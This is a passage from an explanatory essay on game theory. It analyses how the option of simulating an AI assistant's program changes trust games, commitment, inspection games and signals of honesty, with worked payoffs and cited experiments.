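These examples are small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, Kovařík and colleagues ask how much computation it takes to predict how simulation will affect the outcome.

If the payoffs are generic and the fee is below the first breakpoint above zero, a computer can find equilibria in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the number of cells in the payoff table. Under these conditions, each player uses at most two actions, so the computer can use the best response to each action to list the combinations of Alice's action, Bob's baseline and his deviation that might form an equilibrium. The list contains at most two combinations for each action of the player with fewer actions. For each combination, the computer solves a two-by-two game and checks that no other action does better.

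Kovařík and colleagues conclude that in generic games, one can quickly determine whether simulation is likely to help. This seems a little optimistic, because one also needs to know what the players would do without simulation, and the fast method doesn't find the mixed equilibria of the base game.

Ties between payoffs can make a game with simulation hard to analyse even when the simulation fee is low. Kovařík and colleagues construct a variant of the trust game in which, if Alice trusts Bob and he defects, they go on to play another game G. At low fees, each simulation equilibrium of the whole game contains an equilibrium of G, so finding a simulation equilibrium is as hard as solving G, which can be any two-player game.

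For games in general, it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the base game. Co-NP-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for problems where the task is to show that something does not exist.

1. Take any game G and any number x. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether G has an equilibrium that pays Alice more than x.
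2. Let Alice and Bob first vote on whether to play G, with payoffs that make Bob vote for it whenever she can't see his vote. Alice then votes for it too, so the equilibria are those of G.
3. If Alice simulates Bob, he votes against G because he knows that she will follow. The payoffs for this outcome leave Alice with exactly x after the fee and give Bob more than he could get in G.
4. Simulation is therefore at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the base game exactly when no equilibrium of G pays Alice more than x.

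The proof adds a round of rock-paper-scissors to make sure that Alice simulates Bob even when there is a fee. Simulating him tells her his move, so she can win the round, and the win is worth more to her than the fee.

Trying out different fees may not settle the matter either, because the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet at one of n cafés, which differ in how much she likes them. For every group of k cafés, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random within that group. It survives only if the fee is at least

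(1 − 1/k) × H,

where H is the harmonic mean of what the cafés in the group are worth to Alice. For two cafés worth 1 each, this gives the threshold of 1/2 found earlier. With ten cafés, there are 1,013 groups of two or more, and unless the values happen to coincide, each group has its own threshold.

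## Committing in advance to simulate or to trust

In all the games so far, Alice decides privately whether to simulate, and Bob can only work out how often she is likely to do it. Suppose instead that she can commit to a choice before Bob instructs his assistant, and that he sees her commitment. She is then the leader and he is the follower. Kovařík and colleagues do not analyse commitments by Alice, so the figures below for their original trust game, with its fee of 7, are calculated from the published payoffs.

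### Paying the programmer in front of Bob

The simplest commitment is to pay for the simulation early. Alice gives the programmer a nonrefundable 7 before Bob chooses, and shows Bob the receipt. Simulating then costs her nothing more, so she has no reason to skip it. Bob expects her to simulate him, so he cooperates, and Alice ends up with 18.

Without commitment she gets 16.25, because Bob defects 7% of the time. Her fees average 5.83, and his defections cost her another 2.92 in thefts and missed profits. Paying in advance raises her fees to the full 7 but removes the losses from defection, so she gains 1.75.

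Alice's payment gives Bob a new reason to cooperate only if he sees it and she can't cancel the order after he has fixed his instruction. Even then, there is still an equilibrium in which Bob defects and Alice walks out without reading the report. This isn't very plausible, since she would be ignoring free information that might earn her 25, and the problem disappears if the report reaches her automatically before she decides.

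### Announcing a lottery

Alice can get Bob to cooperate without committing to simulate him every time. Suppose she commits to simulating with probability p and trusting him otherwise. Bob cooperates if p is above 5/6, the rate at which she simulates without commitment. At p = 84%, for example, he expects 24 from defecting and 25 from cooperating. Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 7p, which is 19.12 at 84% and approaches 19.17 as p falls towards 5/6.

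Commitment also makes simulation useful at fees where Alice would otherwise never pay for it. The table shows her payoff at several fees, assuming that the players reach the good equilibrium if there is one and that she makes no commitment that would lose her money. Bob gets 25 whenever they deal.

| Fee | No commitment | Payment in advance | Lottery just above 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16.25 | 18 | 19.2 |
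| 15 | 6.25 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 0 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a fee of 28, each simulation costs more than the 25 Alice can earn from the deal. The lottery is still worthwhile because one time in six she collects the profit without paying the fee.

At a rate of exactly 5/6, Bob is indifferent, so the result depends on how he breaks the tie. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, as described in *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games* (Kroer, 2022), the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and Alice can commit to exactly 5/6. In a weak one, the follower breaks ties against the leader, and Alice has no best commitment, because for every rate above 5/6 there is a slightly lower one that also works. In practice she would add a small margin to 5/6.

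Bob must know the odds without knowing the result of the draw. As Conitzer points out, committing to a mixed strategy differs from drawing an action at random and then committing to it, because in the second case the follower sees which action came up. If Bob saw the result before instructing his assistant, he would cooperate five times in six and steal everything the rest of the time, and Alice would lose 1.7 on average. Whenever he learns that she won't simulate, she ends up 125 worse off than in an honest deal. If the chance of the result leaking to him is above 5.6%, she does better to simulate every time.

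Munich's public transport system had a leak of this sort. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that in equilibrium the fines should cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus suggests that they fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

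### Why a binding promise of trust fails

If Alice commits to trusting Bob without simulating him, he defects and takes the whole 150, and she loses 100. She still loses if she commits to trusting him only some of the time. If she trusts him with probability t and otherwise walks out, he gets 25t on average by cooperating and 150t by defecting. So he defects whenever t is above zero, and she loses 100t on average.

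If Bob is purely selfish, Alice gains nothing by committing to blind trust alone. Trust is useful only as part of the lottery, where the threat of simulation already keeps Bob honest and each percentage point added to the probability of trust saves Alice 0.07 in fees.

This is consistent with a general theorem in von Stengel and Zamir (2010), *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, which shows that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in the game without commitment. The theorem concerns the leader's best commitment, and a leader can still choose a bad one. The analysis of Alice and Bob also assumes that Bob is selfish. If Alice were unsure of his character, trusting him might have some value as a way of finding out.

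In other games, committing not to simulate can be valuable. In the password game, Alice can simulate Bob to learn his password and steal his money, and a simulation fee of 1 leaves her with 1 and him with nothing. If she could commit to never simulating him, he would accept the project and both would get 100. This commitment is harder to demonstrate than payment in advance, because Alice can't produce a receipt to show that she didn't run a simulation. It is probably easier for Bob to keep the relevant code private.

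### Inspectors who announce their rate

The idea that an inspector should announce how often to inspect dates from the 1960s. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) considered a player who has promised to perform a duty and an inspector who may occasionally check. The inspector can announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other player can't make a similar announcement, because that would mean openly threatening to break the promise.

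This asymmetry favours Alice. If Bob could commit to defecting just under 7% of the time, simulating him would not be worth the fee of 7, so she would trust him without simulating him. He would get almost 33.75 on average instead of 25, and she would get barely more than the 16.25 she gets without any commitment. But Bob could hardly make this commitment in practice if he were, for example, a company that had promised to look after its clients' savings, because he would have to announce that he would steal them almost 7% of the time.

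In a survey of the field, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this arrangement leadership and show that it applies naturally to inspection problems. Kroer gives a small example, here with Alice as the inspector:

| | Bob cheats | Bob complies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice inspects | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Alice does not inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cheating hurts Alice even when she catches it, so she wants to prevent it. Without commitment, the solution is as follows.

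1. If Alice inspects with probability p, cheating gives Bob −9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 10p, while complying gives him zero. He is indifferent at p = 1/10.
2. If Bob cheats with probability q, inspecting gives Alice −6q − (1 − q) = −1 − 5q, while not inspecting gives her −10q. She is indifferent at q = 1/5.
3. In equilibrium, then, she inspects 10% of the time and he cheats 20% of the time. Her payoff is −2 and his is zero.

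Now suppose Alice commits to inspecting 10% of the time, or very slightly more. Bob complies, which raises her payoff to −0.1 and leaves his at zero.

Alice inspects at the same rate with or without commitment, and Bob's choice between cheating and complying is equally close. Without commitment, she inspects only because Bob cheats often enough to make it worth the cost. With commitment, she inspects even though she expects to find nothing, so she doesn't stop if Bob always complies. The trust game works the same way. When Alice simulates at a rate of 5/6, she gets 19.17 on average if Bob cooperates and −22.5 if he defects. Without commitment, Bob cooperates 93% of the time, so she averages 16.25.

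*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers two-by-two games in which the inspector wants to inspect only a violator and the other player wants to violate only when nobody inspects. It proves that the inspector does better by committing to the equilibrium inspection rate than without commitment, while the other player's payoff stays the same. The proof requires that the inspector prefers compliance to violation at this rate.

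Avenhaus's model of the Munich ticket checks doesn't meet that last condition. Suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs the operator 1. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, passengers are indifferent between buying a ticket and risking the fine. At that rate the operator collects 3 − 0.05 = 2.95 on average from a passenger who buys a ticket, and 0.05 × 59 = 2.95 from one who doesn't. Announcing the rate might persuade everyone to buy a ticket, but the operator would earn no more. Alice does gain from an announcement, because she receives no fine to make up for a theft.

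Most of von Stengel's paper concerns inspectors who have fewer inspections than periods in which to use them. Suppose an inspector can inspect once in two periods, and the other player, who can see whether the inspection has taken place, wants to commit one violation. If it succeeds, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the violator loses 1 and the inspector loses 1/2. Von Stengel's formulas give the following results:

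- Without commitment, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, the other player violates in that period with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average.
- With commitment, the inspector uses the same probability. The other player waits, and violates in the second period only if the inspection has already happened. The inspector's average loss falls to 1/3.

An announced rate therefore deters violations only while the inspector has inspections left. If Alice dealt with Bob repeatedly and could run only a few simulations, he would behave until he saw her use the last one.

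### Rules about which programs to accept

So far Alice has committed only to simulating Bob. This is enough when the simulation shows her exactly what he will do, but it fails under strategy simulation, where she sees only probabilities. Bob can then choose a program that cooperates just often enough to keep her trust. In the 2024 trust game of Kovařík and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each player 20, the simulation fee is 2, and if Bob defects on Alice's trust, she loses 100 and he gains 100. If Alice commits in advance only to paying the fee, Bob sends a program that cooperates 83.3% of the time. Alice then expects to gain nothing from trusting him, and she loses the fee.

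Suppose she could also bind herself to a response rule: after simulating, she trusts only a program that always cooperates. A shaded program now earns Bob nothing when she looks. When she doesn't look, he would do better to defect outright. His only sensible choices are full cooperation and full defection, as under action simulation. The payoffs, again worked out from the published game, are:

| Alice commits to | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
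|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Simulating every time | −2 | 33.3 |
| The response rule only (good equilibrium) | 17.6 | 20 |
| The response rule and simulating every time | 18 | 20 |
| The response rule and a lottery just above 80% | 18.4 | 20 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the response rule, which is also the commitment Bob has most reason to doubt. Suppose he sends a program that cooperates 99% of the time. By the time Alice reads the report, the fee is already spent, and trusting the program is worth 18.8 to her. Under the rule, she must give that up to punish a deviation that would have gained Bob only 0.8. If the program cooperated 84% of the time, she would give up only 0.8 by rejecting it, so the rule is least believable against the smallest amounts of shading.

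The same difficulty arises with a more lenient rule. If Alice accepts any program that cooperates at least 95% of the time, Bob sends one that cooperates exactly 95% of the time, and the deal is worth 14 to her before the fee. To hold him to that, she must be prepared to reject a program that cooperates 94.9% of the time, even though it is worth almost 14 to her. Whatever threshold she chooses, she has to be willing to give up about as much as the rule secures for her.

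She could make the rule more credible by putting up a deposit of 20 that she forfeits if she trusts a program that fails to meet it. Accepting the 99% program would then leave her 1.2 worse off than rejecting it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) studies commitments of this kind, where a player commits to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome.

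The deposit works only if nobody can renegotiate it between the report and Alice's decision. If Bob would receive it, he would waive his claim, because he wants the deal to go ahead. An outsider might also waive the claim in return for a small payment, since the outsider gets nothing if Alice walks out.

A player who can commit to a response rule can also demand more than honesty. Suppose Bob could choose how to divide the profit of 50 in the original trust game. If she committed to walking out unless she got 40, her threat would be credible, as it would not be without commitment, and a selfish Bob would accept the remaining 10. The commitment power that prevents shading would therefore also let her take most of the gains from cooperation.

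### What Bob can verify

Payment in advance is the easiest of these commitments to verify. Bob needs to know only that the money is gone and that the programmer can run the simulation, because Alice then has her own reason to simulate. The lottery is more demanding, because when the draw requires Alice to simulate, she expects Bob to have cooperated already and would rather keep the 7. Von Stengel notes that an inspector without the power to commit would not inspect in this situation, and imagines a "roulette wheel" that calls for inspections with a probability the other side can verify.

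Alice could combine the two methods. She deposits 7 with an agent before Bob chooses. Once he has fixed his instruction, a public draw determines whether the agent pays the programmer for a simulation or returns the money. If the draw selects simulation, Alice cannot skip it to save the fee. Because the draw takes place after Bob's choice, he also cannot learn the result before choosing.

The agent has to be honest, though, and handing a lottery to an outsider doesn't guarantee that. *Corruption in Customs* (2021) examines Madagascar's main port, where official rules require import declarations to be assigned to inspectors at random. Some assignments deviated suspiciously from chance. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to judge them fraudulent. When a third party took over the assignments, a new form of manipulation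 revived the corruption. The port's lottery decided who would inspect rather than whether anyone would, but Bob would have a similar incentive to influence the draw.

Reputation could take the place of an agent if Alice deals with many Bobs, each of whom can study her record. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, analyses this for security patrols. A defender acts every day and an attacker can watch before striking, so the defender can build a reputation for a particular mixture of actions. This works only for actions that the attacker can tell apart. Among actions that look the same to the attacker, the defender will choose whichever is best at the time.

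This is a serious restriction for Alice, because outsiders may see that she handed over her savings but not whether she ran a simulation first. If they can't tell, she can't build a reputation for simulating, and her best payoff is still 16.25. She would need to make her simulations visible after each deal, for example by having the programmer publish a record of them. A reputation for rejecting shaded programs is also hard to build, because outsiders who see a deal fall through still need to know how the rejected program would have behaved.

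People who have a reliable way to commit don't always use it. In *Limiting the Leader*, Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam (2022) put participants into teams of four for 20 rounds and made one member of each team the leader. Before the others decided how much to invest in a joint project, the leader could commit to monitoring, which divided the revenue in proportion to each member's investment instead of equally. The leader could also claim part of the revenue before it was divided.

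When monitoring was free, just under half the leaders raised investment towards the maximum. When it cost 20, fewer than a quarter of teams did so, mainly because many leaders rarely paid for it. Investment also collapsed when leaders claimed more than a fair share, which suggests Bob might refuse a deal that left him only 10 of the 50.

Unlike in the trust game, monitoring in this experiment changed how the team shared its revenue, and leaders had their own claims to consider. Boosey and colleagues also tested a version with no leader, in which monitoring took effect automatically whenever the revenue covered its cost. Investment there rose quickly towards the maximum, though monitoring still cost 20. Because this version removed both the leader's decision to monitor and the leader's claim, we can't tell from it which of the two had kept investment lower.

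## What checking, trusting and openness reveal about a player

So far Alice has known what Bob wants, and only his action has been hidden from her. But some people would not steal $150,000 even if they were certain nobody would check. If Alice doesn't know whether Bob is one of them, he has a hidden type as well as a hidden action, and a player who checks, trusts or opens their code might reveal something about their character or beliefs to the other player.

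### A population with some honest Bobs

Suppose a share h of all Bobs are honest and cooperate whatever Alice does, while the rest have told their assistants to steal. Alice knows h but cannot tell which kind of Bob she has met. In the original trust game, with a fee of 7, her options are worth:

- 125h − 100 if she trusts blindly
- 25h − 7 if she simulates
- 0 if she walks out

Simulating is better than walking out when h is above 0.28, the threshold found earlier for a single Bob, and better than blind trust when h is below 0.93.

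| Share of honest Bobs | Alice's best choice | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Walk out | 0 |
| 50% | Simulate | 5.5 |
| 80% | Simulate | 13 |
| 93% | Simulate or trust blindly | 16.25 |
| 97% | Trust blindly | 21.25 |

When 93% of Bobs are honest and the other 7% always defect, Alice faces the same odds as with a single selfish Bob who defects 7% of the time, so she earns the same 16.25. But a selfish Bob has a reason to defect 7% of the time, whereas nothing described so far would move the share of honest Bobs towards 93%.

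These thieves keep stealing even when Alice simulates every one of them. Suppose instead that the dishonest Bobs are opportunists who respond to the payoffs in the table. If fewer than 93% of Bobs are honest, the opportunists defect just often enough to bring the overall defection rate to 7%. If half of the Bobs are honest, each opportunist defects 14% of the time. Alice simulates five times in six, as before, and gets 16.25. If more than 93% are honest, she trusts everyone and every opportunist steals.

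Honest Bobs also remove the bad equilibrium if they make up more than 28% of all Bobs. In the original game, Alice could walk out because she was sure that Bob would defect. With this many honest Bobs, simulating earns her more than walking out even if every opportunist defects, and once she simulates, the opportunists have a reason to cooperate.

A bad report shows that Bob is an opportunist, but a good one is only weak evidence that he is honest, and it gets weaker as checking leads more opportunists to cooperate. If half the population is honest, 93 Bobs in 100 cooperate and 50 of those 93 are honest, so a good report raises the chance that Bob is honest from 50% to only 54%. If Alice has visibly paid for the simulation in advance, all the opportunists cooperate and the report doesn't change her estimate.

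Alice could learn more by telling Bob truthfully that she won't check, because only an honest Bob would then cooperate. With h at 50%, this test costs her 53.75 on average compared with the simulation equilibrium. If Bob passes, she can trust him without checking from then on and earn 25 per deal instead of 16.25. Since he passes only half of the time, she needs at least 13 further deals to recover the cost. But an opportunist who expected 13 more deals would cooperate during the test and steal later.

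### Theories of readable character

Several philosophers and economists have supposed that Alice can read Bob's character more directly. The best-known case is Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Bob is stranded in a desert at night, and Alice is the only other driver. He promises her a large reward once they reach his home. He is also transparent, meaning he can't lie convincingly. If he would refuse to pay once he is safe, Alice sees this and drives on, so being disposed to keep his promise saves his life.

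Kovařík and colleagues treat the story as a variant of the trust game with simulation, but note that writers on such problems usually take the predictor's behaviour as given. The driver always reads Bob and always responds in the same way, and because reading him is free, her choice to do so needs no explanation. The main objection is that Bob gains nothing by paying once he is home, so it may be rational to be a person who pays even though paying is not rational. Bob's assistant avoids this difficulty because it only carries out an instruction that he fixed earlier.

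In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier dropped the assumption of full transparency and treated people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty. He compared people who always pursue their own advantage with people who keep agreements as long as they expect the others to keep them too. He argued that those who keep agreements recognise one another often enough to get deals that the purely self-interested miss, so it is rational to become one of them. Critics replied that the benefit comes from looking trustworthy, so someone who could look trustworthy and still cheat would do better than either group. They also argued that even a person with good reason to become disposed to keep agreements may have no reason to keep one when they would gain by cheating.

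Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use "translucent" in a slightly different sense. In their framework, as Kovařík and colleagues describe it, a player who departs from an intended strategy risks the other player seeing the change. This amounts to free but unreliable simulation. If Alice walks out whenever she notices that Bob has switched to stealing, he gains nothing by switching if she notices at least five times in six.

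Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which preferences would survive if only useful ones could. Blushing when lying hurts a person at that moment, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage where deals depend on trust. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells one of Frank's examples, in which two friends open a restaurant. The cook could overstate the cost of the food and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts, so each needs a partner whose feelings would prevent them from cheating.

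Frank's model predicts that honest and dishonest people coexist, because reading people takes effort. If nearly everyone is honest, nobody makes the effort, so the dishonest prosper and become more common. Once they are common enough, scrutiny is worth the effort, honest people find one another, and the dishonest lose business. With the trust game's payoffs, the balance is 93% honest. Frank's mechanism therefore supplies the pressure on h that was missing earlier.

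The obvious objection, as *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* explains, is that any voluntary sign of being a cooperator gives defectors a reason to copy it. Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer answered that emotions such as sympathy both motivate generosity and produce displays that are hard to fake. The paper's own study does not support the idea that a short conversation is enough to pick out defectors.

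*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting pays more whatever the other does. If this is right, emotions may not commit Bob in the trust game either, because he does better by stealing the money once Alice has handed it over. To stop him, a warm feeling towards her would have to outweigh that gain of 125.

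### When the ability to detect honesty evolves too

*Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) models how two traits spread or decline together. Some people are trustworthy because an inner motive makes cheating unattractive to them. Some can detect trustworthiness, and they always bear a cost for this ability. Everyone chooses rationally given these traits, but only material success determines which traits become more common.

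With the trust game's payoffs and a detection cost equivalent to 7 per deal, their formulas reproduce the numbers above. Detectors do better than non-detectors when between 28% and 93% of people are trustworthy. The population stays constant when 93% are trustworthy and five sixths are detectors.

The shares of trustworthy people and detectors don't settle there, however. When more than 93% of people are trustworthy, detection isn't worth its cost and detectors become rarer. Once the share of detectors falls below five sixths, cheats do better than honest people and multiply, which makes detection worthwhile again. Güth and colleagues prove that the two shares circle the resting point indefinitely under a broad class of adjustment rules.

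In earlier work by Güth and Kliemt, players could choose whether to buy the information, and a stable mixture of honest and dishonest people was possible. The cycling therefore depends on people having a fixed ability to tell the two apart. Alice instead decides each time whether to pay the programmer, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying the model here.

One side result does carry over. If fewer than 28% of Bobs are honest, a rational Alice never checks Bob by simulating him. But suppose a few Alices check anyway, out of curiosity or fear of being cheated. They find the honest Bobs and deal with them, while every other Alice refuses to deal with any Bob. Honest Bobs then do slightly better than dishonest ones and become more common, perhaps until checking is worthwhile for ordinary Alices too. The process fails if too many Alices trust by mistake, since dishonest Bobs gain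 from those mistakes.

Güth and colleagues also allow for errors in Alice's reading of Bob's character. If she is right 90% of the time for honest and dishonest Bobs alike, a reading at a fee of 7 is worth buying only when between 52% and 90% of Bobs are honest, a much narrower range than with perfect readings. If her accuracy is below 67.5%, a reading at that fee is never worth buying.

Readers must be even more accurate for honesty to earn Bob more than theft. Suppose every Alice pays for a reading and follows it. If she is right with probability a, an honest Bob earns 25a and a thief earns 150(1 − a), so the honest Bob earns more only if a is above 6/7, or about 86%. This is slightly more than the five sixths needed with Halpern and Pass's translucent players, because a fallible reader also turns away some honest Bobs. Gauthier's requirement that people judge one another better than by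 guessing is far too weak for this game. The threshold is high because a trusted thief earns six times as much as a trusted honest Bob, and it is hard to believe that people judge strangers so accurately.

### Whether opening the code is a signal

Bob can make himself easier to simulate by sharing his assistant's source code. Doing so isn't necessarily evidence of good character, even though a thief might seem to have something to hide.

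Suppose opening the code costs every Bob the same small amount, or nothing, and Alice then simulates five times in six. At that rate, stealing earns Bob 150/6 = 25 on average, as much as cooperating. If Alice walks out on anyone who keeps the code closed, honest Bobs and thieves both open it, so seeing it open tells her nothing about which kind she faces. Charging more to open the code doesn't separate them either, since a charge of 10 leaves each with 15 and a charge of 30 drives both away. Open code is useful because it lets Alice simulate, and she would be mistaken to treat it as a substitute for simulation.

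*Cooperating to show that you care* describes two ways a signal can separate honest senders from dishonest ones. Honest senders may lose less by sending it or gain more from it. Good fighters risk less by picking fights because they are less likely to get hurt. A hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, so begging can be worth the effort only for the hungry one. For open code to show that Bob is honest, a thief must lose more by opening his code than an honest Bob would, or gain less from it.

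Opening his code would earn a thief less if Alice simulated more often. If she simulated 90% of the time, he would expect to earn 15, so a charge between 15 and 25 for opening the code would deter thieves but not honest Bobs. However, if only honest Bobs opened their code, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and thieves would start opening theirs again. Prepaid simulation solves this because a thief then earns nothing by opening his code, so even a tiny charge deters him.

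Alternatively, opening the code could cost thieves more. A thief may have to pay someone to disguise the part that siphons off the money, or risk prosecution if outsiders read it. If the extra cost is 50, an opportunist is indifferent between stealing and cooperating when Alice simulates half of the time. So she simulates less often, but the defection rate stays at 7%, for the same reason that heavier fines in the inspection game reduce inspections rather than violations. An extra cost above 125 would stop stealing altogether, but as a penalty rather than a signal of character.

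*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models how people judge one another's behaviour and suggests a kind of sacrifice that does reveal character. In the model, patient people are more willing both to contribute to a joint effort at the start and to repay trust later, so observers can infer trustworthiness from the contribution. The inference depends on the link between these two kinds of willingness. The contribution itself need not benefit anyone, so the model also covers displays of loyalty that achieve nothing else.

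If preparing the code for outsiders costs Bob 30 and Alice simulates newcomers five times in six, a Bob who plans to steal once and disappear won't pay, because he expects to gain only 25. A Bob who hopes for four honest deals expects 100, so he pays. Alice can therefore infer from his payment that he plans to stay, as long as she simulates newcomers at least four times in five. Below that rate, stealing once would be worth more than 30, so a Bob who plans to steal would pay too.

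### When refusal is bad news

Even if openness proves little, refusing to open the code might still count against Bob. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed how silence can be strong evidence against the party that stays silent. For example, five companies might have assistants that steal 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The safer Alice thinks a company is, the more she invests with it, and she can check any disclosed rate for free.

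1. If nobody discloses, Alice expects a theft rate of 20% from each company. The companies at 0% and 10% do better by disclosing.
2. The average among the silent companies is now 30%, so the company at 20% discloses.
3. That leaves an average of 35%, and the company at 30% discloses.
4. Only the worst company has no reason to speak, and Alice correctly treats silence as a sign of a 40% theft rate.

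The argument holds only if disclosure is free and truthful. (Bob might disclose code other than the code he runs, which is a separate problem.) Alice must also know that each company has something to disclose, and she must check what it discloses.

That last condition fails in the trust game. When Alice simulates only five times in six, a thief earns 25 by opening his code and nothing by refusing. So thieves open their code along with everyone else, and refusal isn't a sign of theft. A Bob who refuses is more likely to be one whom openness would harm, such as the Bob with a password in the joint project game, who would lose his savings if Alice could simulate him.

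When simulation is certain, refusing to open his code is evidence against Bob, because a confirmed thief has nothing to gain from opening it. But some honest Bobs also refuse, to protect secrets. Suppose half of all Bobs are honest, a fifth of the honest ones have secrets, and the rest are thieves who never open their code. Out of 100 Bobs, 60 refuse, and only 10 of those are honest. Alice needs an 80% chance that Bob is honest to trust him blindly, so she walks out on all 60. But if 90% of Bobs are honest and half of those have secrets, 45 of every 55 refusals come from honest Bobs, or about 82%, and she does better to trust a Bob who refuses than to walk out. How much Alice can learn from a refusal therefore depends on how common honest reasons for secrecy are.

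### Cooperating without looking

People also judge character by how someone decides. A colleague who agrees at once to read a draft makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a repeated game in which Bob can look at how much he would gain by cheating before he decides whether to cooperate. Alice sees whether he has looked, and after each round she decides whether to continue.

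In the trust game, for example, an honest deal pays Alice and Bob 25 each. Another deal follows with probability 75%, so Bob expects 100 in total if he stays honest. If he stole, he would get 150 in a quarter of the deals and 50 in the rest, and Alice would lose 100 each time.

If Bob looks, he will steal when he sees 150, because that is more than the 100 he expects from staying honest. Alice would then lose 6.25 per deal on average (she gains 25 three times in four and loses 100 the fourth time), so she is better off leaving. If he doesn't look, stealing is worth only 75 to him on average, so he prefers to stay honest. It is therefore an equilibrium for Bob to cooperate without looking and for Alice to leave if he ever looks.

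In general, let a be what Bob earns from an honest deal and w the probability of another one. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ the average temptation,

whereas cooperating after looking requires

a/(1 − w) ≥ the largest temptation.

Whether Bob looks matters only between these two limits. If there were a 90% chance of another deal, Bob would expect 250 from staying honest, and Alice wouldn't mind if he examined every temptation.

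Players can come to cooperate without looking even if nobody reasons it out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies at each of 50 payoff values. Some populations came to cooperate without looking, while others ended in constant defection, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs.

Hoffman and colleagues use the model to explain why friends dislike keeping track of favours, and why suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship. They also offer it as an alternative to Frank's account of love. Frank's critics had objected that a person could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only assume that people can't secretly weigh the downsides, because hesitation and questions give them away. This seems more plausible than a permanent emotional bond,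 but a practised cheat might still learn to hide the calculation. Alice can judge Bob's assistant more easily, because she can check whether its code ever looks up how much money there is to steal.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. In one, participants chose whether to learn the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. The other measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to others, and behaved more trustworthily, than people who calculated before cooperating.

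In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues later repeated 26 online experiments, testing one central result from each. The result from Jordan and colleagues' paper did not replicate, even though the new sample had 1,826 observations, compared with 735 in the original. The replication did not test the paper's other findings, but it leaves little direct support for the claim that people use uncalculating cooperation as a signal.

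A related finding has also held up poorly. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people who decided quickly were more cooperative, and suggest that acting on intuition shows others that a person isn't weighing the downsides of cooperating. *Registered Replication Report* repeated an influential 2012 experiment that put some participants under time pressure. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original. But excluding people who missed the limits can by itself produce such a gap if slow deciders differ from fast ones. Together with the analysis of all participants, the results are consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation.

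### What a check tells Bob

Checking can also reveal what Alice thinks of Bob. If he learns that she paid 7 to simulate him, he can infer that she thinks he is at most 93% likely to cooperate. This doesn't matter in the model, because his payoffs are the same whether or not she trusts him, but a real person might be offended.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a laboratory experiment. One participant, in Bob's role, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, who received double. The recipient could first choose whether to require a minimum gift. Requiring a minimum of 10 points reduced the average gift from 23 points to 17.5, and many participants in Bob's role described the control as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20, however, control was worthwhile for the recipient.

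In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. Some people again gave less under control, but the effect was weaker and usually too small to make control a bad choice.

A forced minimum removes some of Bob's options, whereas a simulation leaves him free to choose and only lets Alice see his choice. In the basic simulation game, Bob also can't tell whether Alice has simulated him, so he has no particular check to resent. The risk of resentment arises when she checks openly, as when she pays the programmer in front of him. With a fee of 7, committing in this way raises her payoff from 16.25 to 18. But she has already spent the fee by the time Bob learns of the check, so if more than 7% of Bobs took it as an insult and called off the deal, she would do better to check in secret.

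## When both players can simulate each other

In the trust game only Bob can cheat, so only Alice has a reason to look. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cheat the other (Alice's payoff comes first, as before):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

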